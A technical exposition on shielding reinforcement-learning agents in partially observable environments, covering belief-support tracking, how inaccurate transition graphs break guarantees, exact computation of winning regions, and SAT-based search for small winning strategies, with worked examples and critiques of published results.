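REINFORCE and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) train a neural network that scores each action, and convert the scores into probabilities. Every allowed action gets a positive probability. If the network no longer changes and its scores stay within a fixed range, these probabilities also stay above some positive minimum. Training can push that minimum arbitrarily close to zero, however. If two scores differ by 20, the less favoured action has a probability of about two in a billion. Many versions of PPO add a bonus for varied behaviour, which counteracts this but sets no lower limit on the probabilities.

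Discrete soft actor-critic (SAC) includes such a bonus in its objective. Its ideal policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the expected future return from the action, including the bonus, and α is the weight of the bonus. If α is fixed and returns are bounded, this policy keeps every action's probability above a fixed positive number. But the trained network only approximates this policy, and many implementations change α during training.

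Carr and colleagues list settings such as network sizes and learning rates, but no exploration rates or bonus weights, so it is unclear from their paper which of the five learners kept a minimum probability for every allowed action. A designer can add such a minimum to any of them by having the agent pick uniformly among the allowed actions with probability ε at each step and otherwise follow the learner. With m allowed actions, each then has a probability of at least ε/m. These random choices can lower the reward, but the shield has already removed the dangerous actions.

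## How much of the environment's model a shield needs

A shield's guarantees hold only if its model includes every transition that can really happen. The model doesn't need rewards, because a reach-avoid specification doesn't involve them. It doesn't need transition probabilities either, because the support update and the winning region depend only on which transitions are possible.

*Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (2014) makes the same point for finite-memory policies. Fixing such a policy turns the POMDP into a finite Markov chain, and whether that chain reaches a goal with probability one depends only on its graph.

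### Exact graphs and graphs with extra transitions

In their 2022 study, Carr and colleagues compare the real POMDP with a partial model that has the same states, actions, observations and initial belief, but may have different transition probabilities and rewards. Let P be the real transition function and P′ the model's. They define two relations between the real POMDP and the model:

- The model is graph-preserving if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 exactly when P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. It then has the same transitions as the real POMDP.
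- The model overapproximates the real transitions if P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0. It then contains every real transition and possibly others.

A graph-preserving model provably yields a valid reach-avoid shield for the real POMDP, and an overapproximating model provably yields a valid avoid-only shield.

| Model compared with reality | Avoid-only shield | Reach-avoid shield |
|---|---|---|
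| Same transitions, any probabilities | valid | valid |
| All real transitions and some extra ones | valid | safe, but the goal may be out of reach |
| Some real transitions missing | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The result for graph-preserving models follows from the lemma that only the support of a belief matters. For overapproximating models, the tracked support always contains the agent's true state. It does at the start. If it does at some later step, and the agent takes an allowed action and moves to s′, then the new support contains s′, because the model includes this transition and s′ matches the new observation. The shield keeps the tracked support in a region without AVOID states, so the agent never enters one. Extra transitions may add states that the agent cannot be in, but these only make the shield more restrictive.

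For the avoid-only result, the shield's model must include every transition in the real POMDP. Carr and colleagues state this correctly in their formal definition, but the sentence introducing the result reverses it. That sentence requires every transition in the model to exist in the real POMDP, which would let a modeler leave out the move into the trap. In the 2025 paper by Carr and colleagues, the formula is backwards and the sentence after it is correct. The definition of a compatible environment in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also requires the shield's model to allow every real transition.

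### A lamp that never flashes

Suppose the lamp in the two rooms is broken, so "look" always leaves the agent where it is. The model still contains the transitions to FL and FR, so it overapproximates the real environment. The shield computed from this model allows only "look" at {L, R}. The agent never enters the trap, but it looks forever, no matter how it learns.

In the real environment, {L, R} is not winning for the reach-avoid specification, just as in the earlier variant with "wait" instead of "look". The winning region computed from the model still includes {L, R}, because the model's path to the goal uses a transition that doesn't exist. Giving every allowed action a minimum probability doesn't help, since the flash itself has probability zero.

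If the model has transitions that the real environment lacks, every real run is still a run of the model. A policy that avoids the trap in the model therefore also avoids it in reality. But a policy may reach the goal in the model only because of an extra transition.

A modeler who is unsure about the lamp can treat doubtful transitions as possible when they lead to danger and as impossible when they lead to the goal. *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea for fully observed problems. It assumes that the transition function lies in a known set, and that an adversary may pick a different member at every step. An action counts as progress only if it has a positive chance of moving closer to the goal under every function in the set. The algorithm repeatedly removes the states from which the agent cannot force such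 progress, along with the states from which the adversary can push the agent into them, until there are none left to remove. This takes polynomial time for the common types of uncertainty set.

When the lamp is doubtful, applying the same rule to the belief supports of the two rooms removes {L, R} from the winning region and leaves the other five. The designer then learns before training that an agent starting at {L, R} has no guarantee of reaching the goal.

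### Rooms that swap unnoticed

Suppose the lamp works, but whenever the agent stays in the dark or returns to it, there is a 1% chance that it ends up in the other room. The agent doesn't notice the swap, and the model omits it. The agent sees the flash of FR and goes back into the dark. The tracked support is now {R}, but the agent is in L with probability 1%. The shield allows "right", which leads from L to the trap. An agent that always obeys the shield and takes the exit straight after a flash falls into the trap in about 1% of episodes.

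The tracker and the winning region fail together because both use the same graph. If the graph included the swap, the support after a flash would be {L, R} instead of {R}. The supports {L, R}, {FL} and {FR} would no longer be winning, since the agent could not infer from a flash where it will be one step later. Only {L}, {R} and {goal} would remain, so an agent starting at {L, R} would have no winning policy. The winning region cannot be used to correct the tracker's mistake, because "right" is safe for an agent that knows it is in R. The faulty model also satisfies the backwards version of the condition, since every transition in it is real.

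The mistake can sometimes be detected. If the agent looks again at {R} and the lamp flashes in L, no state in the tracked support can explain the flash, so the update returns an empty set. A program could stop the agent at this point, but an agent that goes straight to the exit gets no warning. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more elaborate check, in which a program watches for events that break the shield's assumptions about the environment, then repairs the specification and computes a new shield. The program needs to observe the environment's state, and it reacts only after the unexpected event has happened.

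A transition missing from the model does no harm until it occurs, so if the missing transitions have a total probability of at most q at each step, the chance of an accident within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a million and n is 100,000, this bound is about 9.5%. Four of the five learners in the 2022 study trained for that many steps.

### The price of caution

Carr and colleagues (2025) argue that precise models are hard to build because they require a lot of data or expert knowledge, while a system's limitations are often known. In their Obstacle grid, for example, each command moves the agent one or two cells. The shield needs only this information, which an engineer may have without knowing how often the agent slips.

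A modeler who is unsure which transitions are possible can add extra ones, but this makes the supports larger. If the agent starts in the first column of the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid and moves east twice, it is somewhere in columns 3 to 5. If the model also allows moves of three cells, the support covers columns 3 to 7. A trap just south of the agent's row in column 7 then makes the shield block "south", although the agent cannot be in column 7.

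The loss is much greater in the two rooms. If the model includes the swap but the rooms never swap in reality, the agent has to keep looking forever, and no reach-avoid shield exists for {L, R}. In the extreme case, a model in which any action might lead anywhere has no winning region. Every modeler therefore has to treat some remote possibilities as impossible, and the shield's guarantee doesn't cover them.

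Sensor errors have the same effect, because a shield has to allow for every reading that a state might produce. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tests a support-based shield on systems with noisy perception. In TaxiNet, an aircraft uses a neural network to estimate its position on the taxiway. The network is wrong often enough that no support is winning, so the shield blocks almost every run from the first step. On a version of Obstacle with 50 states and three observations, about 98–99% of runs got stuck, with every action blocked, and 1–2% failed. Scarbro and Mangal don't explain the failures, which a support-based shield with a complete graph would prevent. On CartPole, where the observation nearly identifies the state, the same shield worked about as well as the other shields.

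They propose a shield that uses probabilities instead. It assumes the transitions are known exactly but estimates the observation probabilities from labeled data, with a confidence interval for each. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every belief that fits the intervals. The shield gives the agent more freedom than the support-based shield, but its guarantee is much weaker. In their tests, an allowed action always keeps the system safe for the next step if the shield is right about the current state, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for H steps is βᴴ. Even with β = 0.95, the highest value they tried, that probability is only about 36% over TaxiNet's 20 steps. When they tuned the shield for the fewest failures on TaxiNet, 25.5% of runs failed and 21.5% got stuck.

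### Learning the graph from samples

Observing a transition once proves that it exists, but its absence can't be proved by sampling. The chance of missing a transition with probability p in y samples is at most (1 − p)ʸ, a bound that *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) uses to decide when to treat an unseen transition as absent. The 1% swap has about a 37% chance of being missed in 100 samples, and it takes 459 samples to bring that chance below 1%. If p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough to keep the chance of a miss low.

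A common remedy is to assume a known minimum probability for every transition that exists. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) computes a lower confidence bound on the probability of each observed successor. If these bounds add up to more than one minus the minimum, the action cannot have another successor. For example, suppose that 757 samples of an action all lead to the same state. At an error level of 0.1%, the lower bound for this transition is just above 99%. With a minimum probability of 1%, this rules out any other successor.

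From the learned intervals, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build a shield that keeps the risk of breaking a safety rule below a chosen limit, whatever the true probabilities within the intervals. The guarantee holds with the confidence of the learned model, which was 95% in their experiments. They tested two versions of each of three environments, drawing between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action and starting from either the graph or only the minimum probability. Their shields stayed within the risk limit, while shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often exceeded it when there were few samples. With too little data, the new method sometimes could not produce a shield. The samples also have to include dangerous actions, so they must come from a simulator or from earlier accidents.

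Certifying that an agent reaches its goal runs into a similar problem. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) considers a fixed policy and a process that moves to the goal with a small probability ε at each step and otherwise stays put. Until a sample shows the move, the data look exactly as they would if the goal were unreachable. To certify with 95% confidence that the agent reaches the goal, any method needs at least about 3,000 samples if ε is one in a thousand and three million if it is one in a million. Since ε is unknown, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough on its own to settle whether the agent reaches the goal.

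Akshay and colleagues can certify the goal when a minimum probability m is known. However, their bound on the number of samples is a polynomial in D / (m/2)ᴰ, where D is the largest number of steps any state needs to reach the goal by its shortest path. For m = 10%, this expression is 16 million at five steps and about 100 trillion at ten. They leave open whether the exponential growth in D is necessary. In tests on seven small models, the certificate was valid on all seven, but their condition for validity failed on three.

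Both of these 2026 papers assume that the data record the true state. In the two rooms, the agent's record contains only "dark" and flashes, so someone would have to infer a swap from sequences such as a flash in R followed by a flash in L. Scarbro and Mangal handle hidden states but assume that the transitions are known. None of the three papers covers a POMDP with an unknown transition graph.

Even a correct graph can go out of date as a system wears out or its owner modifies it. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated vehicle whose shield keeps its distance from each obstacle above the braking distance. This distance is m·v² / (2F), where m is here the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its braking force. If a heavier load doubles the mass, the braking distance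 also doubles, and the old shield lets the vehicle come too close. The paper's method links the shield to the engineering models of the vehicle, so a change in mass or braking force automatically updates the shield. It responds only to changes that someone has entered into those models.

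## Computing the largest winning region exactly

Given a correct transition graph, a program can compute the maximal winning region by elimination. It starts with all supports that contain no AVOID state and removes those from which the agent cannot be sure of reaching the goal. Each removal can disqualify other supports, so the program repeats the check until there are none left to remove. The remaining supports are exactly the winning ones.

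### The algorithm

The steps follow from two lemmas that Chatterjee and colleagues prove in their paper on optimal costs.

1. Put every support that contains no AVOID state into a set W.
2. For each support U in W, find the allowed actions, which are those whose successors all lie in W.
3. Form all pairs (s, U) where U is in W and s is a state in U. Draw an arrow from (s, U) to (s′, U′) if an allowed action at U can move the environment from s to s′ and U′ is the support that the agent then has.
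4. Start from the pairs whose state is in REACH, follow the arrows backwards, and mark every pair along the way.
5. Remove every support that has an unmarked pair. If this removes anything, go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In a pair (s, U), s is the agent's actual state and U is what the agent knows. If the pair is unmarked, an agent that knows only U may be in s, and from there no sequence of allowed actions leads to the goal.

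In the two-room example, W starts with six supports, which form seven pairs:

| Pair | Allowed actions | Shortest path to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| (goal, {goal}) | look, left, right | already there |
| (L, {L}) | look, left | left |
| (R, {R}) | look, right | right |
| (FL, {FL}) | look, left, right | any action, left |
| (FR, {FR}) | look, left, right | any action, right |
| (L, {L, R}) | look | look (with a flash), any action, left |
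| (R, {L, R}) | look | look (with a flash), any action, right |

Step 4 marks all seven pairs, so the algorithm stops after one round and returns all six supports.

A variant without the lamp needs three rounds. Suppose "wait" replaces "look", there are no flash states, and the agent starts in a lobby H that has its own observation. Any action in the lobby leads to the goal with probability 1/2 and to L or R with probability 1/4 each.

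| Round | Supports in W | Unmarked pairs | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {H}, {L, R}, {L}, {R}, {goal} | (L, {L, R}) and (R, {L, R}) | {L, R} |
| 2 | {H}, {L}, {R}, {goal} | (H, {H}) | {H} |
| 3 | {L}, {R}, {goal} | none | none |

The lobby passes the first round because it has a path to the goal. But every action there may also lead to {L, R}, so once {L, R} is removed, the lobby has no allowed action left.

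### Why the result is the maximal region

Every support in the result is winning, because allowed actions never lead out of W and every pair has a path of allowed actions to REACH. An agent that picks uniformly at random among the allowed actions reaches the goal almost surely, by the earlier argument about minimum probabilities.

The paths may use different actions for different states of the same support, even though the agent cannot tell these states apart. An agent that tries every allowed action will eventually take the right ones for its current state, and the wrong ones never lead out of W, so it can keep trying.

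The result also contains every winning support, because no round removes one. Suppose W still contains all winning supports, as it does at the start, and let U be one of them. A policy that wins from U takes only actions whose successors are all winning. These successors are in W, so the actions are allowed. The policy also reaches the goal from every state in U, so step 4 marks every pair (s, U), and U stays in W.

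By the same reasoning, no round removes a member of a productive set that contains no AVOID states, so the maximal winning region is also the largest such set. Junges and colleagues call this region a greatest fixpoint, meaning the largest set that the procedure leaves unchanged. Their own SAT-based method instead enlarges a small region.

The algorithm always stops, because every round except the last removes at least one support. But the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike. If n(z) states have observation z, there are

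Σ_z n(z) · 2ⁿ⁽ᶻ⁾⁻¹

pairs, including those with AVOID states. In the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid, where about 58 states look alike, this comes to about 8 × 10¹⁸. Storing a single mark for each pair would take about an exabyte. If the initial support is known, the program can restrict itself to supports that can follow from it, which leaves the verdicts on these supports unchanged. This helps in models like the prime-number loops, where few of the possible supports ever occur.

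### Why supports alone are not enough

Junges and colleagues define a simpler model, the belief-support MDP, which drops the pairs and treats the supports as the states of an ordinary MDP. Every successor of a support gets some positive probability, and a support counts as a goal if all its states are in REACH. A standard algorithm can then find the supports from which the agent reaches a goal support almost surely.

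This can give the wrong answer in both directions. The two cases below are worked out here.

In one of them, the support MDP has a winning policy but the POMDP does not. Two states, X1 and X2, look the same. Action a takes X1 to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves it in place, and it always leaves X2 in place. Action c takes X2 to the goal and X1 to the trap. The goal and the trap have their own observations.

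At {X1, X2}, action c may lead to the trap, so only a is allowed. Playing a leads to either {X1, X2} or {goal}. In the POMDP, an agent in X2 stays there however often it plays a, so an agent that is equally likely to start in X1 or X2 reaches the goal with probability 1/2. In the support MDP, however, every attempt has the same positive chance of reaching {goal}, so repeating a appears to succeed almost surely.

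The support MDP goes wrong because it treats the attempts as independent. Each failure is evidence that the agent is in X2, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed. The chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/6 on the second and 1/10 on the third. After ten failures it is 1/2,050. The agent can never safely switch to c either, because the probability that it is in X1 never reaches zero.

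The earlier example with four states had the same problem, but there a losing subset of the support revealed it. Here, {X1} wins by repeating a and {X2} wins by taking c, so checking the subsets misses the problem. The pairs reveal it because the only allowed action at {X1, X2} takes (X2, {X1, X2}) back to itself. Step 4 therefore never marks this pair, and step 5 removes the support.

The program must compute the allowed actions for each support, not for each state-support pair. Otherwise it would permit a at (X1, {X1, X2}) and c at (X2, {X1, X2}), and both pairs would have a safe path to the goal. An agent could follow these paths only if it knew which state it was in.

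In the other case, using the support MDP wrongly excludes a winning support. For example, a process may have one action, which moves from a start state S to the goal G with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays put, where S and G look the same. From the first step on, the agent's support is {S, G}. This is not a subset of REACH, so the support MDP has no path to a goal support, even though the agent reaches G almost surely. With state-support pairs, (S, {S, G}) has an arrow to (G, {S, G}), whose state is in REACH, so {S, G} stays in the region.

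A modeler can also avoid this error by giving the goal its own observation. This doesn't change whether the agent can win, because an agent at the goal stays there whatever it does and can therefore act as if it had not arrived. A goal that shares its observation only with AVOID states causes no error, since no winning support contains an AVOID state. A separate observation doesn't help with X1 and X2, where the goal is already visible.

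Lemma 2 in the paper by Junges and colleagues states that if a belief is winning in the POMDP, its support is winning in the support MDP. The process with S and G is a counterexample. Junges and colleagues then use the lemma as an equivalence, but X1 and X2 contradict the converse. If the REACH states share no observation with other states, the lemma is true as stated, but its converse can still be false.

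Chatterjee and colleagues use pairs of a state and a support in their proof, but in a remark after it they also suggest computing the winning supports from the support MDP alone. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, warn that "belief-support information alone is inadequate" for more general goals. They require a check that every underlying state wins, and they also use state-support pairs to do it.

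None of this affects the AVOID half of the specification. Every state in a successor support came from some state in the previous support, so the program can trace any path of supports backwards through real states. If an AVOID state appears in a support, the agent may therefore end up there. Reaching the goal from every state, however, requires tracing the path forwards from each one, which is not always possible, as X2 shows. For an avoid-only rule, the program can skip the pairs and keep removing supports that have no allowed action until every remaining support has one. A shield built from the support MDP also keeps the agent out of the trap in the example with X1 and X2, although it may keep the agent from the goal too.

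### Storing supports in decision diagrams

A program that lists supports one by one soon runs out of memory, so Junges and colleagues store them in decision diagrams, which describe a large set without listing its members. A decision diagram works like a flowchart in which each node tests one bit of a string and has one branch for 0 and one for 1. The end of each path gives the result, such as "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram stores identical parts only once and skips bits that make no difference.

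A support becomes a string with one bit for each state of the POMDP. If five of 65 states are traps, a diagram for the set of all strings without a trap needs only five tests, one for each trap bit, although the set has 2⁶⁰ members. Sets without such regular structure can need diagrams almost as large as a full list of their members.

The program also needs a compact description of how one support leads to the next. Junges and colleagues write it in JANI, a language for models of this type, and hand it to Storm, a program that checks properties of such models. Each state of their model has three parts: the bits of the support, a new observation and the last action. The observation and the last action are needed only in the middle of a step, because the model splits every step into two:

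1. Draw an observation. The agent chooses an action. An observation z gets positive probability if some state in the current support can move to a state with observation z. The model stores the observation it draws and the chosen action.
2. Update the set. The bit of each state s′ becomes 1 if s′ has the stored observation and the stored action can lead to s′ from some state in the old support. Otherwise it becomes 0. The model then clears the stored observation and action.

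In the two-room example, the bits could stand for L, R, FL, FR, goal and trap, in that order, so {L, R} is 110000. If the agent chooses "look", the model can draw "dark", "flash in L" or "flash in R". If it draws "flash in R", the update sets the bit for FR to 1, because "look" leads there from R, and sets all other bits to 0. The result is 000100, or {FR}.

The split keeps the description short because, once the action and the observation are fixed, the program can set each bit by its own rule without considering the new values of the other bits. The number of rules grows only with the number of states plus the product of the number of actions and the square of the number of observations. The 8 × 8 Obstacle grid with four actions needs about 130 rules, although the model has 2⁵⁸ supports.

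Junges and colleagues use the same symbol p for every positive probability of drawing an observation. The diagrams then contain only the values 0, p and 1, which keeps them smaller. The probabilities of one action may not add up to one, but this does not affect the result because the check uses only the graph.

Storm solves the support MDP without pairs, so the method can make both of the errors described above. Junges and colleagues report that on their test problems its regions matched those from their SAT-based search, which does check a path for every state. A corrected version could run the elimination algorithm on diagrams with a few extra bits for the true state, such as seven bits for 65 states.

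Decision diagrams had already been used in automated planning, and Junges and colleagues describe their method as essentially a reimplementation of earlier work on strong cyclic plans under partial observability. The diagrams can grow large during the computation even when the description is short, and the method ran out of time or memory on most of the test problems.

### Goals that never end

Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express tasks that a reach-avoid specification cannot, such as "keep returning to the charging station". Its formulas combine statements about the current state with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The reach-avoid specification is "eventually REACH and always not AVOID". The formula "always eventually C" requires the agent to visit C infinitely often, and "eventually always C" requires it to stay in C forever from some point on.

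To handle such goals, a program translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state at each step depending on which statements are true. For "always eventually C", the automaton needs two states, "C holds now" and "C does not hold now". A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits its accepting states, here "C holds now", infinitely often, which is called a Büchi condition. Pairing every POMDP state with every automaton state gives a larger POMDP in which the agent has to meet this condition. For example, a 50 × 50 grid has 2,500 cells, so a three-state automaton produces a POMDP with 7,500 states.

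The elimination algorithm needs only small changes for a Büchi condition. Accepting states replace the REACH states, but the agent may leave them. The algorithm also has to remove every support that has no allowed action. If every remaining pair has a path to an accepting state, an agent that chooses randomly among the allowed actions keeps returning to accepting states with probability one.

Zhou and colleagues search only part of the supports. They first assume that the agent can see the state and find the groups of states in which it could stay forever while visiting accepting states again and again. They then keep only the supports that contain at least one state from such a group. Among these, they look for groups of supports in which the agent can stay forever and get from any support to any other. They test each group and keep it if all its supports are winning. According to the paper,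 every other winning support leads almost surely into one of these groups, so a planner doesn't need the rest of the winning region.

This made the search fast when few states belonged to accepting groups. In a rock-collecting problem where the goal was to eventually stay with a good rock forever, Zhou and colleagues' method took 0.08 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid and 0.21 seconds on a 7 × 7 grid. When the goal was to sample a good rock and then reach an exit without ever touching a bad one, it took 42 and 105 seconds. The largest model in their tests had 43,200 states and took about 190 seconds.

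The winning region can guide a planner instead of defining a shield. The planner's reward for a belief is the highest probability that the belief assigns to any single winning support. If the agent is in such a support with probability 80%, it can follow the policy for that support and succeed at least 80% of the time. The planner cannot add the probabilities of several winning supports, because they may require different policies.

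Their test of a group contains a shortcut that brings back the error with X1 and X2. If a group includes a support made up only of accepting states, the algorithm accepts the whole group without building pairs, on the grounds that the agent can get from any support in the group to any other.

A small extension of the example, worked out here, shows why this fails. Suppose action a keeps the agent at the goal, while c takes it from the goal back to X1 or X2 with equal probability. The agent must visit the goal infinitely often and avoid the trap. The supports {goal} and {X1, X2} form a group, since c leads from {goal} to {X1, X2} and a may lead back. Since {goal} contains only an accepting state, the shortcut accepts both supports. But an agent in X2 that is only allowed action a never reaches the goal again, so {X1, X2} is losing. Accepting this group would make the planner's guaranteed success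 probability too high.

Building pairs for every group would prevent this, but the algorithm would reject the whole group, including {goal}, from which the agent wins by choosing action a forever. Instead, the algorithm has to remove {X1, X2} and examine the rest, as the elimination algorithm does.

### Where exact answers exist

Deciding whether a policy can almost surely satisfy a goal of the form "always eventually C", a Büchi condition, is EXPTIME-complete, just like almost-sure reachability. The same question is undecidable for "eventually always C", a coBüchi condition, but becomes EXPTIME-complete if the policy may use only finite memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) lists these results.

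Even a finite-memory policy for a coBüchi condition may need to remember more than the support. Chatterjee and colleagues show this with six states that look alike:

| State | Action a leads to | Action b leads to |
|---|---|---|
| X | X′ | Y |
| X′ | Y′ | X |
| Z | Y | Z′ |
| Z′ | Z | Y′ |
| Y | X or Z, with equal probability | X or Z, with equal probability |
| Y′ | X′ or Z′, with equal probability | X′ or Z′, with equal probability |

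The agent starts with all six states in its support and has to stop visiting Y and Y′ at some point. Each state can be reached by a and by b from some other state, so the support never changes. A policy based on the support alone must therefore always play a, always play b, or always mix them in the same way, and in each case the agent keeps returning to Y and Y′. An agent that alternates between a and b eventually moves back and forth between X and X′ or between Z and Z′, and never visits Y or Y′ again. This agent has to remember which action comes next, and no list of winning supports contains that information.

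Zhou and colleagues translate a formula into a Büchi condition on a larger POMDP, and state that the best probability of satisfying the formula in the original POMDP equals the best probability of meeting the Büchi condition in the larger one. The undecidability result implies that this cannot hold exactly for every formula, because an algorithm for Büchi conditions could then also decide coBüchi conditions.

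In the process with S and G, the agent satisfies "eventually always G" almost surely without doing anything. But the type of automaton that Zhou and colleagues use has to guess when G starts to hold forever, and a wrong guess cannot be undone. If the agent has to make this guess and picks step n, it is still in S with probability (½)ⁿ. The agent can make this probability as small as it likes, but not zero, so no policy wins almost surely in the larger POMDP. A region computed from the larger POMDP can therefore leave out supports that are winning in the original one.

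The gap between Büchi and other LTL goals disappears for revealing POMDPs. In a revealing POMDP, the agent has a positive probability of learning its exact state each time it enters one. The two rooms don't qualify, because an agent that returns from a flash to the dark room observes only "dark". They would qualify if, for example, the room number lit up on one visit in a hundred and the other states kept their own observations.

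For revealing POMDPs, deciding whether some policy satisfies a goal almost surely is EXPTIME-complete, even for parity objectives, to which every LTL formula can be translated. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the smallest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Asadi and colleagues also show that if policies can succeed with probability arbitrarily close to one, some policy succeeds with probability exactly one. An algorithm can approximate the best success probability in exponential time, which is impossible for POMDPs in general. Their proof reduces a parity objective to a simpler one, in which the agent must reach, and know it has reached, a state from which it can satisfy the parity objective almost surely.

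The pairs are also unnecessary for reach-avoid goals in a revealing POMDP. After any allowed action, the agent may learn its exact state s, which shrinks its support to {s}. A path of supports traced backwards from the goal to {s} must lead to s, because {s} contains no other state, so the agent can follow that path from s. In the example with X1 and X2, an agent that repeats a would eventually learn that it is in X2 and could then safely choose c.

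## Searching for small strategies with a SAT solver

The elimination algorithm works through every support, although many problems have a winning policy that needs little memory. In their paper on small strategies, Chatterjee and colleagues fix the number of memory states in advance and use a SAT solver to search for a winning policy of that size. They search over the states of the POMDP, which avoids building the exponentially larger model of supports.

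### Why only "played or not played" matters

A memoryless strategy gives each observation a probability distribution over actions. There are infinitely many such distributions, but whether the strategy wins depends only on which actions have positive probability, because only these affect the graph of the resulting Markov chain. The search therefore only has to pick a non-empty set of actions for each observation, and the agent can choose among them with equal probability. The two-room example has three actions and five observations, so there are seven possible sets for each observation and 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations in total.

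Some problems require a set with more than one action. Suppose states X1 and X2 look the same to the agent, action a leads from X1 to the goal but does nothing in X2, and action c leads from X2 to the goal but does nothing in X1. If the agent is in X2, always playing a keeps it there forever. If it chooses randomly between a and c, it reaches the goal almost surely from either state.

This simplification fails for limit-sure reachability, where the agent only has to come arbitrarily close to certainty. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues give an example in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024). The agent observes nothing and can either wait or commit. Waiting eventually moves it from a bad starting state to a good one. Committing leads to the goal from the good state and to failure from the bad state. No policy reaches the goal with probability exactly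 one. Suppose each wait succeeds half the time. An agent that commits with probability 1% at each step reaches the goal with probability 98%, but one that chooses evenly between waiting and committing reaches it with probability 1/3, even though both use the same set of actions.

For a threshold below one, such as 95%, even finding a memoryless policy that meets it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Nobody knows whether that problem is in NP.

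### Why the problem is NP-complete

A memoryless strategy wins exactly when, from every state it can reach, some path of actions it plays leads to the goal. The path may use any of these actions, but the reachable states must include every state that any of them can lead to. AVOID states need no separate treatment because an agent that enters one stays there and so cannot reach the goal.

A program can check this condition with two quick graph searches, which puts the problem in NP. To show that it is also among the hardest problems in NP, Asadi and colleagues translate 3-SAT into it. In 3-SAT, the task is to make a formula such as

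(x or not y or w) and (y or not v or not w)

true by choosing a truth value for each variable. The corresponding POMDP has one state for each of the six entries in the formula, plus a start, a goal and a dead end. From the start, chance takes the agent to the first entry of one of the two clauses. The agent observes only which variable the entry contains, and its actions are "true" and "false". If its action makes the entry true, it goes to the goal. Otherwise it moves to the next entry, or to the dead end if there is none.

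The entries "not y" and "y" give the same observation, so a memoryless strategy has to treat them alike. A strategy that plays one action per observation is therefore an assignment of truth values, and it wins exactly when the assignment makes every clause true. Randomizing between actions doesn't help, because a winning strategy may not play any action that could lead to the dead end. An agent with memory could win without a consistent assignment by giving y one value in the first clause and another in the second.

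### The formula for memoryless strategies

The SAT formula has three groups of variables, each of which is true or false:

- A(z, a): the strategy plays action a with positive probability when it observes z.
- C(s): the strategy may reach state s.
- P(s, j): some path of at most j played actions leads from s to the goal.

In the table, z(s) is the observation that state s gives, and k is a user-chosen limit on path length. The constraints follow the version by Junges and colleagues, who added AVOID states and made the action variables depend on observations. The original version has a variable for each state and action, and extra constraints that make these variables equal for states with the same observation.

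| In words | Formula |
|---|---|
| The strategy may reach every state of the initial support. | C(s) for each s in it |
| It plays at least one action for each observation. | A(z, a₁) ∨ A(z, a₂) ∨ … |
| It never reaches an AVOID state. | ¬C(s) for each s in AVOID |
| If it may reach s and plays a there, it may reach every successor. | C(s) ∧ A(z(s), a) → C(s′) for each transition from s to s′ under a |
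| From every state it may reach, the goal is at most k steps away. | C(s) → P(s, k) |
| A goal state is zero steps from the goal, and no other state is. | P(s, j) for all j if s is in REACH, otherwise ¬P(s, 0) |
| Any other state is within j steps if a played action may lead to a state within j − 1 steps. | P(s, j) ↔ A(z(s), a) ∧ P(s′, j − 1) for some a and some successor s′ under a |

In the two-room example, suppose the agent starts at {L}. The solver can set A(dark, left) to true, which makes C(goal) true. Since "left" leads straight to the goal, P(L, 1) is also true, so the formula is satisfiable with k = 1.

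No memoryless strategy wins from {L, R}, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The first constraint makes C(L) and C(R) true, and C(trap) has to be false, so the strategy can play only "look" in the dark. P(L, k) is then false for every k, which violates the fifth constraint.

The constraints force C(s) to be true for every state the strategy reaches, but they don't force it to be false elsewhere. A solution may therefore set C(s) to true for a few extra states. This is harmless because those states must satisfy the same constraints, so the strategy wins from them too.

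### What an unsatisfiable formula proves

A satisfying assignment yields a winning strategy for any k, but an unsatisfiable formula rules out all memoryless winning strategies only if k is large enough. Setting k = |S|, the number of states, is always enough because a shortest path never visits a state twice.

With a smaller k, an unsatisfiable formula means only that no memoryless strategy wins while keeping every state it reaches within k steps of the goal. For example, an agent at the start of a ten-cell corridor can win by going forward ten times, but the formula for k = 9 is unsatisfiable. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest starting with a small k and raising it until the solver finds a strategy.

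Large values of k take a lot of computation, because the formula needs a variable P(s, j) for every state and every j up to k. To avoid this, Junges and colleagues later replaced these variables with a single real-valued rank per state.

### Adding memory

A finite-state controller has a fixed set of memory states, an action choice for each of them and a rule for moving between them. Chatterjee and colleagues extend the formula to controllers with μ memory states by using these variables:

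- A(m, a): the controller may play a in memory state m.
- M(m, z, a, m′): if the controller plays a in memory state m and then observes z, it may move to memory state m′.
- C(s, m): the environment may be in state s while the controller is in memory state m.
- P(s, m, j): from s and m, the goal is at most j steps away.

The constraints are the same as before, with pairs of a state and a memory state in place of states. For each transition from s to s′ under a, for example, the fourth constraint becomes

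C(s, m) ∧ A(m, a) ∧ M(m, z(s′), a, m′) → C(s′, m′)

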